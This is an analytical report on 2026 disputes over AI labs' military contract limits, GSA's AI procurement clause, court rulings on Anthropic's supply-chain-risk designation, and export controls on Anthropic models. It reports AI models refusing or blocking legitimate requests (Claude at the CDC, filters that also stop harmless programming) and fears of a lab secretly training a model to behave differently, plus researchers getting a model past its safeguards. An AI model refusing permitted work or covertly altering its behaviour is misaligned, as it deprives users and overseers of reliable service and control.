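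The published text gives the claim limited support. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its date, 25 January 2023, but it does so in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. A Pentagon lawyer could argue that the testing standard is fixed but the human-control standard changes whenever the policy does. Tillipman also thinks the date is inconclusive without the rest of the contract.

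This became a practical question in June, when President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. If the new version requires less human control, OpenAI could insist on the 2023 standard, and the Pentagon could answer that the company had agreed to follow department policy. OpenAI would then have to decide whether to end the contract over a disputed reading of a document the public can't see.

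OpenAI's technical controls might prevent such a dispute or start one. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the filters and other safeguards around its models, and that these will let it check for itself that nobody crosses its red lines. But the contract also lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and it's unclear from the published text whether the Pentagon can make OpenAI remove a filter that blocks a lawful use.

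Tillipman finds this ironic, because the Pentagon had objected to a private company constraining the military and then signed with one that may be able to block requests as they arrive. At an all-hands meeting, Altman was less confident about this power. He hoped having the best models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". He also expected at least one rival, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever officials wanted.

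OpenAI claims that its agreement has more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Anthropic had clearer limits on paper but little ability to enforce them. If OpenAI's filters work as described, they could prevent more misuse than Anthropic's limits did. But they would protect the public only as long as OpenAI wants to keep them and the Pentagon tolerates them, and nobody outside the arrangement can check whether either is still true.

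### What the red lines left out

Anthropic's two limits allowed most military work. Amodei listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the Pentagon's uses of Claude, and he said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. Journalists reported that the military had used Claude in its operation in Venezuela. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets inside Palantir's Maven system during the Iran campaign.

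Neither red line forbids this. The people under surveillance were presumably not Americans in the United States, and a weapon isn't fully autonomous if a person approves each target. But that person may not give each approval much thought. If a model proposed 200 targets in an eight-hour shift and one officer had to review them all, the officer would have less than two and a half minutes for each, hardly enough to question the model's sources. Anthropic would still have no grounds for complaint, because a person would have approved each target.

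In June 2026, Amodei answered a question about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Whether or not the military used Claude in that strike, Anthropic's red lines would not forbid using it to help plan a similar one if a person made the final decision. To cover this risk, a limit would have to address how officers verify a target, how long they have to do it, and what records they keep. The Senate's draft defence bill covers some of this, but neither lab's red lines cover any of it.

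This is partly because of how Anthropic sees its role. Amodei accepts that the military makes military decisions, and a supplier that approved individual strikes would be much closer to having the "veto" Hegseth complained about. The two red lines were never written to protect foreign civilians, though people who admire them may think they do. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told TechRadar that the biggest losers were ordinary people and civilians in conflict zones. She expects secrecy to severely hinder attempts to understand how military AI affects them.

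### The Pentagon's later agreements

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, which reproduces part of a Just Security article, lists them as SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle.

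The announced phrase contains no limit beyond the law. The contracts may still include some, since OpenAI's agreement combines similar wording with more specific prohibitions. But a company that wanted credit for stricter terms would have good reason to publish them, as OpenAI did. More than 100 Google employees had asked in February for limits like Anthropic's, and nothing in the announcement suggests they got them.

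The list also shows why it may be hard to tell who is responsible for a limit. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run clouds that host other companies' models. If the military reaches a lab's model through one of them, the lab may have promised certain safeguards, while the host controls the computers and a contractor such as Palantir controls the application. One company could then see a breach that only another company's contract forbids.

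OpenAI reported in March that the Pentagon planned a working group of labs, cloud providers and its own officials to discuss new capabilities and privacy. Such a group could agree on common definitions of terms like "domestic surveillance", which would be more useful than eight private definitions.

### The federal clause on lawful use

Civilian agencies nearly got a similar rule. In March 2026, GSA proposed a standard clause for AI contracts in its draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have required suppliers to give the government an irrevocable licence to use their systems "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's "discretionary policies".

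The draft did not require suppliers to retrain their models, so a lab could apparently have kept refusals trained into its model, but not a separate filter that enforced its own policy. Ruling out such filters would have removed the method OpenAI relies on most at the Pentagon. The draft also restricted when a supplier's staff could look at government data, so the supplier would have had trouble finding misuse even if its policy still applied.

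Small suppliers would also have had to vouch for labs they had no power to negotiate with. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's analysis, gives the example of a company with 200 employees that uses a lab's model in a document tool it sells to the Department of Veterans Affairs. An agency and its supplier could have agreed to revise the licence for a particular order, but the supplier would have needed the agency's consent to restore a limit that it normally gets by default.

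After industry objected, GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence from its June draft. The new licence covered only the purposes and work defined in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Suppose an agency buys a chatbot to answer letters from the public and later wants it to screen immigrants' social media. The March draft would have allowed this if the screening was lawful, but the June draft would have required a contract that covered the new work, which the lab could have refused to sign.

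GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause applies to new GSA solicitations in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and officials can add it to existing contracts. GSA adopted it as a deviation from its normal regulations, which let it act at once. A formal rulemaking with another round of public comment will follow.

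Under the final clause, GSA's terms still take precedence over a supplier's policies and terms of service where they conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A lab that wants to prevent a particular use would therefore do better to have the contract define the permitted work narrowly than to depend on its usage policy. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that the industry will keep objecting to this order of precedence.

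The final clause could help detect misuse, though it would help the government more than the lab. It requires a system that works through intermediate steps to give the agency a summary of the steps it records, including an audit trail. The agency's own inspectors could use those records to find an official who misused a model. They may be more able to do this than the lab, which can't see why the official made a request.

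GSA also softened its rules on political bias. Earlier drafts required suppliers to follow detailed "unbiased AI principles", which the final clause mostly replaces with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards accuracy and objectivity. Tillipman welcomed the change in Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). But the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, doesn't know what that means. Quinn Anex-Ries of CDT thinks the clause leaves officials a little room to pressure suppliers, though much less than before.

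Such tests could target a model's refusals if an official decided that declining to help with surveillance was ideological. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the government can also suspend its use of a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed a suspension only until the supplier fixed a performance problem. An agency that dislikes a lab's limits can therefore stop using its model without showing that anything is wrong with it.

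## The exclusion of Anthropic and what the courts decided

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, the Trump administration did much more than stop using Claude. Two federal courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether its response was legal.

### The ultimatum and the president's order

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives to discuss the two uses the company wouldn't permit. Anthropic's head of policy later described the meeting to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, and the government didn't dispute her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but he said his many other suppliers had never raised them. He didn't claim that Claude was unsafe or insecure.

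Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers government systems. The department would also stop Anthropic from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Hegseth warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

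These threats are hard to reconcile, because a company can't easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. Judge Rita Lin, who decided the California case, later treated the contradiction as evidence that the department didn't really fear Claude. But the threats worked well together as bargaining tactics, because Anthropic could lose either its government business or its limits, and might not get to choose which.

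Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump posted an order on Truth Social for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in the meantime.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company. Taken literally, this barred those firms from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

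Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed Claude by the end of the following week. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Claude.

The department produced its reasons afterwards, in a four-page memo by Emil Michael dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March. Anthropic received notice the next day, but the determination under one of the two statutes didn't reach it until 19 March, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in the appeals court. By then it had sued. Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

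### The two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws with similar purposes and slightly different wording. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, came from congressional concern in 2010 that a globalised technology industry would let attackers into military systems. The second, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (FASCSA) |
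|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What the law protects | National security systems | Technology the government buys, and the information on it |
| Who can use the power | The Secretary of War | Executive agencies generally |
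| Notice to the supplier | The statute doesn't require it in advance | Normally required in advance, with a shorter procedure for urgent cases |
| Court | Federal district court in California | U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

Under § 3252, the Secretary must also find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and must tell congressional committees which ones he considered. Neither statute gave Hegseth the power to stop military contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work. The government eventually conceded that he had no statutory basis for that part of his post, but he never withdrew it.

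### Why the government feared relying on Claude

The department worried mainly that Claude would fail or refuse to work during an operation. In his memo, Michael described the model as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic might disable it or change its behaviour while troops were fighting. An army can take a radio apart and test its components, but nobody can inspect a large model and predict how it will respond to every request.

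Suppose officers are using a model to sort reports during a missile attack, and it declines one request because it misclassifies the task as help with an autonomous weapon. The officers may not have the few minutes it might take to rephrase the request or switch to another model.

The government had some evidence for its concern. In 2025 Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Michael testified that in a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told him the department would have to call the company "in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's red lines. He also said that an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation.

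Each of these incidents is less alarming in the California court's account. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The executive did nothing to stop the operation, and Amodei told the department before the exclusion that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. The remark about calling for permission is more troubling. It was apparently about a way to relax the limits, not a right to approve missions, but a commander could reasonably refuse to depend on a company answering the phone during a battle.

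The department also argued that better contract terms wouldn't solve the problem, because a supplier that disapproved of the military's work could sign whatever the Pentagon wanted and secretly train its next model to behave differently. The government also said that ordinary procurement rules wouldn't deal adequately with Anthropic as a subcontractor. This is a fair concern, since Claude reached the military through other companies' products, and cancelling the Pentagon's own contract with Anthropic wouldn't by itself remove Claude from them.

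Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to Trump, defended the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Judge Lin had given too little weight to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a crucial supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". He had also filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It was the only one to do so among the many outside briefs on the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic's supporters included former military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity.

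All this is a good reason not to buy Claude. The courts had to decide whether it also justified declaring Anthropic a risk and excluding it from other companies' military contracts.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Lin first blocked the government's actions with a temporary order on 26 March. She wrote that if the concern was "the integrity of the operational chain of command", the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors. But in her full ruling five months later, she could treat most of the important facts as undisputed.

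By then the government had dropped its original concern that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. Michael's memo had relied on that claim, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence for it. Once the military installs a model, Anthropic can't change it or shut it down. To alter Claude, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the department and the cloud companies test before use. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

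That left only the department's claim that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Judge Lin ruled that distrust wasn't enough under § 3252, because the law is about adversaries who secretly attack systems. Anthropic had stated its limits openly and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. She reasoned that if officials could apply the label to any company they found arrogant or difficult, the word "adversary" would no longer limit their power.

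The department had also skipped steps that Congress required. Hegseth declared that no less intrusive measures were available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any. His letters to six congressional committees were identical and didn't discuss alternatives either.

Judge Lin also ruled that the government had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to a fair procedure before the state takes something away. The company lost its right to compete for federal work without a chance to respond. With advance notice, Anthropic could have explained that it had no hidden access to deployed models. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which required the Pentagon to give notice before listing Hesai as a "Chinese military company".

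Anthropic didn't win on every claim. Judge Lin rejected its separate argument that Trump's order exceeded the president's constitutional powers, and she dismissed claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action. Her ruling covered termination orders at eight agencies besides the Pentagon, MeriTalk reported. It doesn't require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department can still end the relationship by ordinary lawful means.

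### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Anthropic had challenged the § 4713 designation in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March, the same day it sued in California. On 8 April, three judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtained AI during a war. But they agreed to hear the case quickly and called its legal questions "novel and difficult", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

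At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). They formed the majority when the court ruled on 25 September. Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing national security work (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

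Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that, for the majority, it was enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could in theory supply updates, whether or not it could access the model after delivery. On this view, Anthropic could "manipulate" Claude just by training it to refuse certain tasks. The judges cited the earlier refusals as evidence, even though Anthropic had since resolved them.

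The D.C. Circuit majority relied on some of the same incidents as Judge Lin but viewed them much more seriously. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority cited evidence that Anthropic had asserted a potential operation would violate Claude's terms of use. Judge Lin had described an executive asking a question, with no indication in the record of what the concern was. The majority asked only whether Hegseth's fears were reasonable and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake.

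The two courts' readings of the statutes didn't directly conflict. According to Steptoe, the D.C. Circuit accepted that § 3252 might require a bad motive and that Anthropic had none. It held that § 4713 had no such requirement because the risk could come from "any person".

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought § 4713 also required malicious intent and that Hegseth had therefore used it unlawfully. She wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a reason to blacklist a supplier. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes the passage.

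Much of their disagreement is about the words "or otherwise manipulate". If a zoo forbade visitors from "kicking, maliciously teasing, or otherwise touching" the animals, a strict keeper would say the rule also bans stroking them. Another keeper would say the first two examples show that the zoo meant harmful touching. The majority reads § 4713 in the first way, and Henderson reads it in the second.

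Henderson's reading better fits a law about threats to supply chains, though the majority has a reasonable argument from the text. Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the verbs and wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But every lab decides during training what its model will refuse, so on the majority's reading almost any lab could qualify as a risk once it disagreed with a department about the model's proper use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would qualify if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

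The courts also disagreed about procedure. According to an analysis on Mondaq, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the department hadn't given the advance notice § 4713 normally requires, but considered the error harmless because Anthropic could respond afterwards. The company did, and the department kept the designation. The majority also cited the urgency of the Iran war.

War is a better reason to act quickly than any the department gave in California. But the military kept using Claude for months, and Michael was trying to sign a new contract the day after the designation. Officials who had time to negotiate probably could have sent Anthropic the memo and asked for a reply.

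### Whether the government punished Anthropic for speaking

The courts disagree most sharply over the First Amendment, which forbids the government from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from continuing, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

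Both courts agreed that Anthropic's public comments were protected and that the government had seriously harmed the company. Judge Lin found that the comments were a substantial reason for the exclusion, while the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" and blamed the failed contract talks. The panel had suggested the same view in April, when it described a refusal by Anthropic as the "impetus" for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces that order.

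The order of events gives some support to the D.C. Circuit's view. Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years without losing any government work. Hegseth made his threat on 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, and made it conditional on the contract. If Anthropic had accepted the terms by the deadline, it could have expected to avoid the designation, whatever Amodei had said in public.

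The evidence on the other side is more direct. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was dealing with the department in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company". The department had accepted the company's limits for two years and given it a Top Secret clearance. Officials raised the idea of a supply chain risk only after the argument became public.

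Judge Lin concluded that Michael was privately trying to make a deal while the president and Hegseth publicly made an example of Anthropic for other companies. That would explain Michael's friendly email of 4 March, which makes little sense if he believed he was writing to a saboteur.

One part of her reasoning is less convincing. The government said in a court filing that it worried Anthropic might secretly alter a model regardless of what the contract allowed. She took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February wouldn't have saved the company. But Hegseth had offered to spare the company if it accepted them, and a lawyer's argument months later is weak evidence of what he would have done.

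The courts were also judging different actions. Governments have more freedom to react to speech when they act as customers or employers than when they use the state's power over everyone. Judge Lin considered the designation together with a ban across the whole government and Hegseth's order to military contractors, actions no ordinary customer could take. The D.C. Circuit was reviewing an exclusion from one department's purchases, which looks much more like a customer's decision.

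Even so, Anthropic's speech probably had some connection to the designation, since Michael himself cited its dealings with the press. Most likely, Anthropic lost the contract because of its refusal, and its public defiance was part of the reason it was also punished. The government's lawyer did little to dispel that impression in California, where he wouldn't give a yes or no answer when Judge Lin asked whether officials could cancel a contract solely to stop criticism of the president.

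### Rehearing and the position of contractors

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reported for Law360 that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. That argument is hard to reconcile with how the panel itself described the questions in April, and with a ruling that could apply to any technology supplier.

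Full courts rarely agree to rehear a case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks this one has a better chance than usual because of the dissent, the conflict with California and the importance of the issues. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks a rehearing is likely. He points out that the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are not much to base a forecast on. The request was still pending when he wrote on 20 November.

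The government has also appealed Judge Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. In the meantime, each of the government's actions has a different legal status.

| Government action | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Threat to use the Defense Production Act | Never carried out, so neither court ruled on it |
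| Trump's order to all federal agencies | Unlawful, according to Judge Lin |
| Hegseth's ban on contractors dealing with Anthropic | Unlawful, and the government concedes it had no statutory basis |
| Designation under § 3252 | Unlawful, and under a permanent injunction |
| Designation under § 4713 | Upheld by the D.C. Circuit, with a request for rehearing pending |

Contractors have had trouble working out what this means for them. The National Law Review advises them to treat the § 4713 designation as an active requirement. The Mondaq analysis says they don't have to remove Claude until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe pointed out in October that the department still hadn't posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly. A company can probably keep using Claude for its own accounts or commercial customers, as long as it keeps the model out of its Pentagon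 work.

### What a lab risks by refusing

A lab can still refuse a government's terms. Neither court suggested that Anthropic had to sign, and both left the Pentagon free to buy from another company. The dispute is over what else the Pentagon may do to a lab that refuses.

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a lab that refuses could lose its own contract, and the department could also keep the lab's models out of other companies' work for that department without having to prove hostile intent. Other departments could try the same approach, because executive agencies generally can use § 4713. A lab that sells mostly through partners, as Anthropic did at first, would be especially exposed.

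Judge Lin's ruling would make it harder for officials to ban a lab from the whole government or tell military contractors to drop it entirely. The government's concession about Hegseth's ban on contractors may be the most useful part of the case for other labs, because it doesn't depend on how the courts read either statute.

But a lab can't count on a court to help in time. Almost a month passed between Trump's post and the first order blocking it, and no court suspended the § 4713 designation. By the time the D.C. Circuit ruled, the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Claude. A smaller lab might have gone out of business before winning even half its case.

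The rulings also give labs reasons both to explain a refusal publicly and to keep it quiet. A lab that explains its refusal in public can claim First Amendment protection, which helped Anthropic in California. A lab that refuses quietly would have a weaker claim, but it might give officials less reason to punish it. If a lab publishes its limits before a dispute begins, officials can't easily portray them as a pressure tactic. A record of polite communication also helps, as Judge Lin relied heavily on Amodei's respectful emails and his offer to assist with a transition.

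The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" also makes it riskier for labs to enforce their own limits. Anthropic's lack of control over Claude helped it in California, but OpenAI's filters give it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. OpenAI has little to fear as long as the Pentagon accepts those filters. If the two ever disagree about whether a blocked request was lawful, the filters that enforce OpenAI's red lines could also give the Pentagon grounds to call the company a supply chain risk.

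Labs also don't know whether a government could force them to supply a model. Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so the courts didn't have to decide whether it lets officials remove a lab's restrictions or require the lab to retrain a model that refuses.

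## Government control over model releases

In February, Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to supply a model. In June, the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models. Two weeks later OpenAI, which was on better terms with Washington, held back a new model because officials asked it to. The two cases suggest that when the government is worried about a release, a lab on good terms with it may get a request rather than an order.

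### The earlier disagreement over Mythos

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld it from the public. About 50 organisations, including the NSA, got access for defensive work through the Project Glasswing programme. Anthropic then planned to add about 70 companies, but the White House objected, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*.

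Besides the security risk, officials doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power and may have feared that new customers would slow the government's own use of the model. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied, "Compute is not a constraint." Officials seem to have relied only on persuasion, and by early June Anthropic had expanded the programme anyway. Relations with the White House were improving at the time because agencies wanted Mythos despite the Pentagon's supply chain designation.

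On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order asking labs to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. An earlier draft set the period at 90 days. The order states that nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Officials had 60 days to work out the details, so no procedure existed when Anthropic released its next models a week later. But several sources in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* said the government had told Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test.

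### How an export order reached a model in the cloud

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule applied both inside and outside the United States, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff.

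The Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send these letters quickly. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had gone through no interagency review and hadn't needed one, S&P Global (2026) reported.

It isn't obvious that Anthropic was exporting anything, because the models stay on the provider's servers. A user in Toronto gets answers but never receives the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or its source code. To cover this user, Commerce had to treat access to the model as an export of the model. To cover a foreigner in Chicago, it also relied on the "deemed export" concept, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to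 that person's home country.

This went well beyond earlier practice. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked it. The regulation Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality.

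Commerce's best argument may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese labs of this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the argument weak. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version a computer runs, but the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. This is a good comparison, though distillation may be a more practical way to copy a product.

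Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the company may have little left to sue over.

### Why Anthropic shut off everyone

The order covered foreigners, but Anthropic shut off access for Americans too because it couldn't tell them apart. The order took effect immediately, and the company said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic usually knows which account sent a request, but that account may belong to a firm with 500 employees, some of them on work visas. The request may also come from software running unattended. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned businesses that foreign staff could be using the models through internal tools that send requests automatically.

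Serving only American companies wouldn't have solved this, because they also employ foreigners. When Commerce let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June, its letter explicitly covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, suggests that the total shutdown may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, since the shutdown turned a dispute about foreign access into a problem for every customer. But Anthropic also had good reason to be cautious, because a company that guessed wrong about someone's nationality would have broken the law.

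### How serious the flaw was

The order followed Amazon's report that its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the technique exposed only routine defensive work, and several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities.

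Anthropic had a commercial interest, but it named the models it had tested, and officials have published nothing comparable. Roytburg reported that dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the behaviour normal for a model built to write secure code. So this flaw was probably minor, but the government may have known of others. Kessler told the committee that Commerce had acted on its own evaluation of the risks and not on "a phone call", but he didn't say what the evaluation had found.

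A senior official gave Fox Business a different reason, saying that Anthropic had responded recklessly to the concerns and had lost the administration's trust. A source close to the company responded that officials had given no details on their first call and had simply asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two sides also disagree about whether Amodei was at a wellness retreat that day.

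Nobody outside those calls can tell who behaved worse. If the official is right, a more cooperative response might have kept the models online, which is the best evidence in this episode for staying close to government. It would also be worrying if a company's manner on a call affected export controls, because rudeness doesn't make a flaw in its model more dangerous.

### What Anthropic agreed to

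Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security problems, help write standards for later models, and report malicious use to the government, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Anthropic had also trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The new filter also stops harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says that researchers from CAISI, the Commerce Department's own testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If the researchers found the old safeguards that strong, it is hard to see why the flaw justified a recall.

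Anthropic announced further commitments the same day. It would give the government earlier access to important models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help with the tests, and set aside computing power for government research. It would also share reports on misuse before publishing them. Anthropic was already doing some of this and didn't say which parts Commerce had required. The commitments didn't change the company's two limits on military use. Despite its break with the Pentagon, Anthropic ended June working more closely with the rest of the government than before.

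### OpenAI's restricted launch

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6, a family of three models, on 26 June, the same day Commerce let Mythos 5 return. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to begin with a small group of approved partners. About 20 organisations got access. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI would submit names and the government would respond. OpenAI released the models to the public on 9 July, after officials gave it what the company called a green light.

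| | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| When the government stepped in | Three days after launch | Before launch |
| Notice | An order with immediate effect, after phone calls the same day | Talks that had begun before 12 June, according to a source |
| Legal form | Compulsory export licence | A request, which OpenAI called voluntary |
| Customers affected | Every user of both models | Everyone except about 20 partners |
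| Duration | 14 days until about 100 organisations regained Mythos 5, and 19 until Fable 5 began to return | 13 days from preview to public release |
| Terms of release | A new filter and promises on security, standards and reporting | "Many changes", which Altman didn't describe |

OpenAI had an easier time because it could plan its announcement and no customer lost a model it was already using. But the public waited almost two weeks for GPT-5.6, only six days less than Fable 5 was offline. OpenAI also disclosed less about its concessions. In Smillie (2026), *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but gave no details.

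Good relations may have helped OpenAI. Axios' source said that the company had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic had to withdraw its models. But by its own account, Anthropic had also worked closely with the White House, Treasury and Commerce for ten weeks, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Anthropic's open conflict was with the Pentagon, which didn't issue the export order. Hegseth celebrated the order on X, but that doesn't show he was involved.

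Timing could explain much of the difference. Officials could ask OpenAI to wait because GPT-5.6 wasn't out yet, but Fable 5 was already on sale, so they could restrict it only by taking it away from people. Also, no rival is known to have reported a flaw in GPT-5.6 to the White House. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three, also seemed slightly less capable than Mythos 5, although Axios' source called it "Mythos-like" and gave that as the reason for the request.

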